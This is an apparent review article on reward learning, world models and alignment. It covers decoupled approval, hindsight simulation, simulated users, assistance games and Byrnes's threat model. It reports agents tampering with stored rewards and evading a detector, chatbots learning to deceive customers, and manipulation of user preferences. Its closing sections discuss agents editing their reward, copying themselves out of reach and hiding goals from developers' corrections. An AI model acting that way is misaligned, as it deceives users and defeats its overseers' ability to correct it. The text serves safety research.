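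Human labels may even favour the wrong network. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons, and in ten of them they prefer a clip with fake diamonds because they mistake them for real ones. Both networks score the two clips in each pair 3 points apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is about 0.05 when a network's scores agree with the rater's choice and 3.05 when they disagree. The network that scores clips by what the rater believes has a total loss of about 49. The one that scores them by what is true has a loss of about 79, because its scores disagree with the raters ten times. Without the ten mistaken answers, the losses would be equal, and the result would depend on which network is easier to learn.

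Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. After a theft, a convincing picture in front of the lens would make people believe the diamond was safe, even if the system's world model had predicted it would be gone. It is difficult to get the system to report what its model predicts about the diamond rather than what people would conclude from the image.

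Developers could stage some tampering, for example by covering the lens and taking the correct label from a hidden second camera. This would penalise a network that only reports what the first camera shows. But the training would include only tricks that the developers know how to stage, and the network might learn to report what a person with two cameras would believe. A planner that searches for high scores could still find a trick that works on both cameras.

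Everitt and colleagues therefore support belief-based rewards only conditionally. If the agent has no incentive to change its world model, the relationship between the world and the belief states remains stable. People can then interpret the belief states in principle, but they still have to work out what the states mean.

### Asking about one action while taking another

An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, which may already have corrupted that feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a method that separates the action taken from the action that receives feedback. The method needs neither a world model nor a translation of the model's states.

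1. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. A supervisor rates the other, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. The algorithm uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely.

Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button that adds 10 to every rating, which the supervisor rates 0. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, it observes 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes separately from the action it gets feedback on, and it presses the button half the time. This adds 5 on average to the ratings of both actions. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so working is still rated 1 higher and the agent learns to work.

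The argument holds for any corruption that depends on the resulting state s′ but not on the rated action k. If δ(s, k) is the honest rating and c(s′) the amount added, the average policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c(s'))\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(s')]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The average update is therefore the same as with honest ratings, though the corruption can make individual updates noisier. Uesato and colleagues also developed a version for Q-learning, which can still converge to tampering unless it corrects for how often it requests a rating for each action.

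They tested both versions in a simulated 3D world that stored the feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, as in Rahtz and colleagues' arena with the red blocks. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each. It could also step on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10 points, which ended the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

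| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Observed reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
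| True reward, not stored in the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the true reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental disturbances. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same level. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the true reward to produce the approval ratings, and these ratings contained much more information than the reward itself. The comparison with the ordinary agent therefore mixes the effect of decoupling with that of the extra information. Comparing the two kinds of approval isolates the effect of decoupling, which clearly reduced tampering for both algorithms. For policy gradients, the difference in return was too small to mean much with only two training runs per method.

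Approval of the action taken already prevented much of the tampering because these agents maximise only the next rating. They did not seek out the blocks, but they sometimes picked up and threw one they came across on the way to an apple. MONA also does not prevent such one-step exploits, and decoupling can prevent some of them.

Penalising detected tampering is the more obvious remedy, but an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it. The agent moved the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. The detector had missed none of the episodes with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent it had not been trained on. Decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering, and the supervisor in the experiment did not try to penalise it.

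However, the method requires a great many human ratings. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and a person giving one rating per second would need more than three years without a break to rate them all. Developers could train a network to predict the ratings, but the agent could exploit the network's errors. The supervisor must also judge actions the agent never takes, without seeing their results. A world model could predict the likely results, but this would bring back some of the incentives that MONA is meant to remove.

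Asking a person about imagined behaviour, as in ReQueST, has a similar advantage to decoupled approval. The behaviour in the clip has not happened, so it cannot have corrupted the person's answer. With either method, though, the agent's earlier actions might have corrupted the feedback.

The proof for decoupled approval has to exclude arbitrary corruption, because no algorithm could learn from the ratings if the agent could replace them all with the same number. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise their own rating, for instance by persuading the supervisor that they are good ideas. Choosing the action to be rated separately from the action taken does not remove this incentive, because the persuaded supervisor will rate the self-aggrandising action highly whenever the agent asks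 about it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions to begin with, but they have not proved it.

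## World models that include the person giving feedback

The person who rates a chatbot's behaviour makes up most of its environment, whereas a robot's rater is usually a small part of its environment. A chatbot's world model therefore has to predict people, including those whose feedback trains it. Such a model can help a program learn what people want, but a planner could also use it to work out how to get good ratings from them.

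### What a language model has to predict

A language model needs no learned world model while it writes a response, because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes this transition as "usually known and deterministic".

Researchers still class preference training of language models as model-free because the algorithms don't use the transition to look ahead. A typical one is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to the TRPO algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used. The language model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and PPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The episode usually ends with the response. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) argues that the task then reduces to a bandit problem, in which an action earns a reward but does not affect the next state, so a world model would not help.

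That changes when the conversation continues. The user might accept the answer, rephrase the question or give up, a search tool might return nothing, and a website might reject an order. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the environment's transition function. If o_t is the conversation up to the user's message number t and a_t is the assistant's reply, the world model has to predict

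$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

which amounts to predicting the user's next message. If the user is asking for advice, the model also has to predict what they will do with it and how that will turn out.

### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot falsely says that a particular television has it. The customer is pleased, rates the chatbot highly and buys the wrong television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trace such failures to the timing of the feedback. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction.

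Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a judgement. Write EU(s, z) for the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the person acts on state of mind z. The two kinds of feedback average it over different beliefs:

$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

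Here b^H is what the person believes after the conversation, and P^W is what the world model predicts. If developers leave the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot's claims cannot change P^W. The claims still affect what the person decides to do, which is the purpose of advice.

In the experiments, the procedure was as follows.

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
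2. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement.
3. An evaluator compares two such conversations, with the outcomes in view, and prefers one.
4. PPO or DPO trains the chatbot on these preferences.

Liang and colleagues tested shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features, which the chatbot could see but the customer could not. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an option that failed the requirement. For a suitable option, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,850 when $1,480 was enough gave 0.8.

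A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator, so the training preferences did not come from people. The table shows the shopping results for a smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
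| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing, although they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time.

Liang and colleagues then tested a Llama-3-8B chatbot, trained with DPO, on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement.

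| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. People rated the two chatbots about equally until they saw the results, so more ratings of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

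The tasks suited simulation because the outcome was a single fact about a product. Simulating the results of career advice would require predictions years ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ), if rewards span a range of 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But prediction errors build up as the simulation gets longer.

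Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model, since its output does not affect the simulated facts. The chatbot could still exploit existing errors. If the world model wrongly predicted that one brand satisfied every customer, training would favour recommending that brand. The chatbot's own, less accurate model still produced a positive utility, so moderate errors need not cancel the benefit.

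The method lets approval depend on simulated results, which MONA does not allow. Showing people these results helps when they can recognise a bad outcome but not a false claim, unless the agent has made the outcome itself look good.

### Practice with simulated users

A simulated user can also give an assistant practice in longer conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a method that simulates how a conversation might continue after a response and rewards the response for its long-term contribution. A clarifying question can then earn a high reward even though it does not itself provide an answer. In a study with 201 people, the method raised participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

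The simulated user is the world model, and the simulated conversations are imagined trajectories. The assistant usually learns from these conversations with a model-free algorithm, much as DreamerV3's policy does, so it can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Suh and colleagues tested how much the user simulator matters by training several copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulator they trained with. Three simulators were versions of a language model instructed to act as a user. The fourth was the same model after training on messages real users wrote to ChatGPT. The reward came from language models that were given the user's goal and judged each conversation.

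| Practice partner | Win rate over the original assistant | Score with own partner | Score with an unfamiliar simulated user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing model, varied personalities | 61.3% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Model trained on real users | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The win rates come from WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, with other language models as judges. The unfamiliar user was a model trained on later conversations with different assistants. An assistant's score with its own partner is a poor measure of its quality, because some partners are easier to please. The assistant that scored highest with its own partner did worst on the other two measures.

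In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic partner won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable, so the assistant trains on a narrow range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

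A larger role-playing model produced no significant improvement, but enlarging the model trained on real users from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the original from 68.4% to 75.0%. The model trained on real users helped most with open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In mathematics and programming, assistants trained with it did not differ significantly from those trained with the basic role-playing model.

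As an assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations that the simulator was not trained on. Suh and colleagues propose starting short simulations from real conversations and retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. Jiang and colleagues use similar remedies for robots that practise in generated video.

### How closely simulated users match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Both played assigned roles, but the simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake.

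For each kind of behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100$$

where M is the simulator's value and H is the people's. If people showed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulator in 5%, the similarity would be 2 × 5 / 25 × 100, or 40. An overall index combines such scores with how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

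The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%.

Training on real users did not guarantee a good score. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, and reported that it resembled real users more closely than prompted assistants did. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it scored only 62.0. This score need not contradict Suh and colleagues, who used a larger model, tested open-ended conversation and measured the quality of the resulting assistant. The result suggests that developers should check a simulator on the task they plan to use it for.

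Average scores can also hide differences between groups of users. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An assistant trained on such simulators might adapt well to the users they imitate best but badly to others.

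Some simulators now also provide the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users to rate each reply from 1 to 5 before writing their next message. Assistants trained with these ratings as the reward were about as good as those trained with a separate judge, and training them took less than half the computation.

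The accuracy of the ratings is harder to establish because about 85% of the user reactions in the training conversations contained neither criticism nor praise. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore supplied the reference ratings. The largest simulator's ratings correlated with them at 0.45, and Gemini reached only 0.49 when it played the user.

Naous and colleagues limited the simulated user's thoughts to things a real user could notice. But a user who cannot check a false claim may rate it highly, as Liang and colleagues' customers did. A realistic simulated user would make the same mistake and reward the assistant for the false claim. Realism helps predict what users will say next, but the reward may need to come from a judge who knows more than the user.

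### An assistant that plans around a person

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, include the person in the planner's search. They model the situation as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

The person takes actions a^H, the assistant takes actions a^R, and θ is the person's goal. Only the person knows θ, so the assistant has to infer it from a^H.

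In their test, the person builds a house in Minecraft from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The building area measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block belongs somewhere, placing it there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should wait and watch.

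AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero's tree search. Its network outputs a policy and a value, and also predicts the person's goal and next action.

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It applies both actions to the blocks, using the known rules of the game.
4. It adds them to the history h′ and averages the reward over the possible goals:

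$$\hat R = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Because the predicted goal depends on the history, the search can take into account that the person's next action will reveal more about it.

The comparison below used one simulated person, trained to imitate recorded players, and houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
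|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero did equally well without search at test time, so its advantage came from training. The experiment does not show how much of that advantage came from planning, because AssistanceZero's network also learned to predict the true goals of the training episodes directly.

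Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, an assistant trained to imitate a human expert at 1.7 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on human preferences. They point out that more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater could hardly tell whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The results therefore show that modelling the person can work better than imitation or PPO, but not whether it works better than preference learning.

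### When the model of the person is wrong

The assistant's training depends on a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight ways of building one. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's individual actions, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO, trained to build well | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained to build well | 6.85 | 100% |
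| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models trained to build well were much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Assistants that practised with them did worst when paired with other simulated people. The model trained only to imitate people predicted single actions best, but its errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The model that combined imitation with search predicted slightly less well, but it matched people's pace and generally produced the best assistants. As with world models for robots, the most accurate step-by-step predictions did not lead to the best behaviour.

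A wrong model of the person results in some misplaced blocks in Minecraft, but in preference learning it can cause a program to learn the wrong preferences. In a talk titled *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gave the example of someone with an addiction who would ideally like to quit but may, at any given moment, prefer responses that feed the addiction.

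Suppose a program initially assigns a 50% probability to a user wanting to continue gambling and 50% to the user wanting to quit. In its model, someone who wants to continue has a 0.9 probability of asking for betting tips on any given day, and someone who wants to quit has a 0.2 probability. Each request therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "continue" by 4.5, and after five requests the program assigns it a probability of 99.9%. But if people who want to quit also ask with a probability of 0.9, the requests don't help distinguish the two groups, and the probability should still be 50%.

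Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. This helps when the data fit several explanations, for example when people may have liked an answer for its content or for its emojis. She acknowledges that it does not help with systematically biased feedback. In the gambling example, the program started out uncertain, but its wrong model of the person made it confident.

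### Learning preferences and changing them

A program can use a model of a person to simulate their reactions and treat those reactions as evidence of what the person wants, as in direct learning. But if a planner uses the same model to score plans by the predicted reaction itself, it can raise the score by changing the person's mind.

Dragan describes an assistant that has to book a table at a fully booked restaurant. It might persuade the user to want a different restaurant and get a good rating for doing so. Suppose the user values a meal at restaurant A at 10 and one at restaurant B at 4. A is full, and a clever sales pitch would raise the user's value for B to 9.

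| Assistant's message | Rating on the spot | Outcome by later preferences | Outcome by present preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A is full, but B has a table | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A false claim to have booked A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A sales pitch for B | 9 | 9 | 4 |

A planner that maximises the immediate rating makes the false claim. Asking for the rating after the meal, as in hindsight simulation, removes the reward for lying but not for the sales pitch, because the pitch has changed the preferences the user judges by. Liang and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because each customer's requirement was fixed.

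Scoring by present preferences removes the benefit of the sales pitch. This applies the idea of current-reward-function optimisation to the person's preferences.

There is already evidence that training on ratings can lead to deception. Liang and colleagues' chatbot learned to mislead customers when trained with ordinary PPO, without a planner or a model of the customer. Dragan also mentions research in which training on human feedback raised the ratings evaluators gave while performance on the actual task got worse. As with reward tampering, a planner with an accurate model of the user could find a deceptive message tailored to that user that it had never tried. None of these experiments let a planner try to change what people wanted, so they do not show how likely this is in practice.

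Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the reward depends on the person's true goal θ, not on their feedback. The goal is also fixed from the start, so the assistant cannot gain by changing it. This works in Minecraft because the program has the plan of the house and can calculate the true reward during training, but with real users nobody can supply θ directly.

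For language models, they propose simulating users with written task descriptions and having another model judge whether the assistant completed the task. A programming assistant could be scored on tests that the simulated user cannot see, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user missed. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still exploit errors in the judge or gaps in the task description.

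Details of the reward can also create new incentives. Some PPO assistants got rewards only for the blocks they placed themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might try to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead. With a shared reward, a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

Holding preferences fixed also causes problems. An assistant that ignores changes in a user's preferences may cause them by accident, as can happen with changes to a reward function. People sometimes want help changing their minds, for instance when learning a subject or trying to quit gambling. Dragan notes that a little persuasion can be acceptable in such cases. If the training data contain only mild persuasion that people approved of, a reward model may learn that more persuasion is always better, and a planner that searches for high scores would then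 favour more than anyone approved.

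## Reward, learned values and the agent's own goals

An agent can end up pursuing something other than what its reward model rewards, even if nobody has deceived the raters and the model scores every outcome exactly as people would. For example, a green sign hung over the exit in all of the maze robot's training mazes, so its value function learned to give high values to cells under green signs. In a new maze where the green sign hangs over a cupboard, the robot may head for the cupboard instead of the exit.

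The cupboard is three steps away, and leaving through the exit takes seven. A planner that looks three steps ahead predicts no reward on either route, so it chooses by the value of the last cell it would reach. In training, the cell under the sign was one step from getting out and had a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the plan to reach the cupboard scores 0.9³, or 0.73. Three steps towards the real exit score 0.9³ × 0.9³, or 0.53, even if the value function is accurate on that route. The robot goes to the cupboard, although its world model correctly predicts that the cupboard has no way out.

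A longer plan solves the problem here. Seven steps are enough to include the reward for leaving, which is still worth 0.53, while a seven-step plan that ends under the sign scores only 0.9⁷, or 0.48. But a planner can rarely look far enough ahead to include every reward that matters.

Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent but pursues something that merely coincided with reward during training. Unlike over-optimisation, it can occur even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

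### Plans judged by learned values

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of model-based agents, built a wider argument on this weakness. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes (2021) assumes that developers will eventually combine four parts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

1. The world model learns to predict what will happen and forms concepts along the way, such as "exit" or "football".
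2. The planner proposes plans.
3. The value function takes the world model's concepts as input and scores each plan. The agent carries out plans that score well.
4. The reward function, which developers write, issues rewards for what actually happens. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the value function.

The reward function affects the agent's next decision only through the value function, and the two functions take different inputs. A reward function might check whether someone is pressing a button or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. The value function can score anything the world model has a concept for, including the idea that the universe is infinite or a plan to alter the reward function. Past rewards don't directly measure how good such ideas are, so their scores depend on how the value function generalises.

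Byrnes lists several ways for this to go wrong. Many value functions fit the same rewards, as the green sign shows. The learning algorithm may credit the wrong concept for a reward. The concepts can also change. In one of his examples, an AI system that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything is conscious. Its old values now apply to a different understanding of the world, and it no longer values human lives above those of ants.

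In the discussion of the threat model, a commenter objected to Byrnes's original claim that the value function will differ from the reward function. It is supposed to differ. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation for the given reward and transition probabilities P:

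$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares the value function with the sum of future rewards. The problem is now more precise, but it remains. The robot's value for the cell under the sign violates the equation because the true value there is much lower than 1. The commenter added that a value function must be accurate on average and almost never catastrophically wrong.

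The same commenter asked why a planner that can simulate the future needs a value function at all, when it could add up the rewards. Byrnes replied that the agent often cannot calculate what the reward function will do, such as when the reward depends on whether a person will be pleased. Preference learning partly solves this problem, because it produces a reward model that the planner can apply to any predicted state. Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent planned this way without a value function, so its plans could not go wrong in the way Byrnes describes. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both rely on learned values beyond a short horizon, so his argument applies to them even with a perfect reward model.

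### Why learning does not always correct the error

When the robot reaches the cupboard and gets no reward, it lowers its value estimate for that cell. If it keeps learning, it will soon stop going there. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that misgeneralisation usually corrects itself like this. He makes exceptions for actions that the agent cannot undo and situations that it deliberately avoids.

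The value function can learn from an irreversible action only after the damage is done. If the sign hung over an open stairwell, the robot would fall the first time it made the mistake. Byrnes is more concerned about plans to edit the reward function or to copy the agent to computers that its developers do not control. After either, developers may no longer be able to correct anything.

His example of deliberate avoidance is a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values. The drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, which would change those values, so refusing it preserves them. Some people go further and take medication that makes alcohol unpleasant, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values. This is admirable in a person, but a developer would not want an agent to edit the reward function that is supposed to train it.

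Both exceptions matter more if the agent does not learn after deployment. A commenter on the threat model doubted that future systems would keep updating their values, because reinforcement learning had been moving towards training on fixed data. Without those updates, the cupboard would keep its value of 1 until developers noticed the problem and retrained the robot.

A better world model does not give the agent the missing values. In Byrnes's example, an observer watches a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the man wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but this is a reason for the observer to queue only if they already want ice cream too. Likewise, a planner can use a world model's predictions of what people want, such as those made by the simulated users in the previous section, to pursue a different goal.

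It is less clear which goal the value function will learn. Suppose an agent gets reward whenever someone presses a red button, which sends a current through a wire in the wall. Byrnes expects the agent to value the button being pressed, and perhaps to seize the button, but not necessarily to break open the wall and connect the wire itself. If it connected the wire once, the reward would teach it to do so again. A commenter thought this balance was too delicate, since a slightly more capable agent might trace the causes from the button through the wire to the reward. Byrnes answered that a person can understand exactly how a drug works without becoming addicted to it.

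During training, the button and the wire always go together, so the rewards fit either goal. Which goal the agent learns depends on which concept the network forms first and how the learning algorithm assigns credit. Neither side has evidence from an agent capable enough to settle the question.

### Rewards taken from the world

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years, instead of from human data. They think ordinary preference training limits what agents can learn. Raters usually judge an action before anyone knows its consequences, so an agent cannot discover strategies the raters don't appreciate.

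They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant could get its reward from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply such rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it. This resembles Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback, but the outcome is real rather than simulated.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. When the user later reports being satisfied or unhappy, the network adjusts the combination. They call this bi-level optimisation. In a simple version, with measurements g_i and weights w_i, it is

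$$r_w = \sum_i w_i\, g_i, \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_w\Big], \qquad \max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\text{user feedback}]$$

The agent learns a policy for the current weights, while an outer process searches for weights that lead to better feedback. This way, a small amount of feedback can guide a lot of learning.

A world model fits into this plan. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would predict how a gym or a podcast might affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next, before recommending it. Experience would keep correcting the model. They present this as a way to connect an agent's reasoning to the world, since an agent that only imitates human reasoning also inherits human mistakes.

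Silver and Sutton expect three safety benefits. An agent that learns continually can adapt when equipment breaks or when its behaviour distresses people. Developers can correct a bad reward step by step, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward once people became concerned, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Real experiments also take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, that reasoning unlike a human's may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

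### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably look like this but thinks the safety plan will fail. His first objection is that an agent could score well on the measurements in ways the user would not want. An agent rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise without end. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner, or first acquire as much money as possible in case it proves useful.

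He then argues that if the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can gain by forcing or manipulating the user into expressing it. He says changing the weights does not help either if every available combination of measurements leads to dangerous behaviour. He compares the set of possible rewards to a snake pit with 100 dimensions.

This depends heavily on the measurements. Suppose a fitness agent has three plans and gets reward for thousands of steps and minutes of raised heart rate.

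| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Heart-rate minutes | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coach the user | 10 | 30 | 40 | 130 |
| Put the tracker on a paint shaker | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Force the user to exercise | 30 | 200 | 230 | 830 |

With equal weights, the paint shaker scores higher than coaching. If the user complains and the outer process raises the weight on heart rate to 4, coaching scores higher than the shaker, so feedback can correct some mistakes in the way Silver and Sutton hope. But forcing the user to exercise scores higher than coaching on both measurements, so its total is higher with any positive weights. A third measurement, such as the number of complaints, could change the order, unless the agent can also prevent the complaints.

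Even if the objection holds, changing the weights may still be useful, but the measurements must distinguish good plans from every harmful plan the planner can find, and a better planner finds more harmful plans. Byrnes argues from examples that every combination is dangerous, and he invites others to write down a reward function that he cannot defeat in this way. Silver and Sutton offer only a sketch, which they describe as one possible approach.

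Another difficulty, raised in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is that developers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Preference learning lets people choose between clips instead, but Byrnes argues that putting a learning algorithm inside the reward function changes the form of the exploit without preventing it. The errors of learned reward models described earlier support his argument.

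He had raised the same kind of objection to Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposes an architecture with built-in cost modules. The planner looks for actions with a low predicted cost. If the agent cannot change a built-in cost, it has one less opportunity for tampering, but developers must still write a cost that is lowest when people get what they want. If the planner also relies on a learned estimate of later costs, that estimate can misgeneralise, as the value of the green sign did.

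### When correction stops working

Developers already deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce profitable systems. He argues that it fails when an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its goal might hide that goal until they can no longer change it.

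This step depends on how the planner is designed. The current-reward agents in the tampering section avoided corrections only if they accounted for future changes to their reward function. Byrnes's agent has a general world model and no rule to leave corrections out, so it predicts everything that affects its plans, including its developers. Developers would have to add such a rule and make sure that the learned value function conforms to it.

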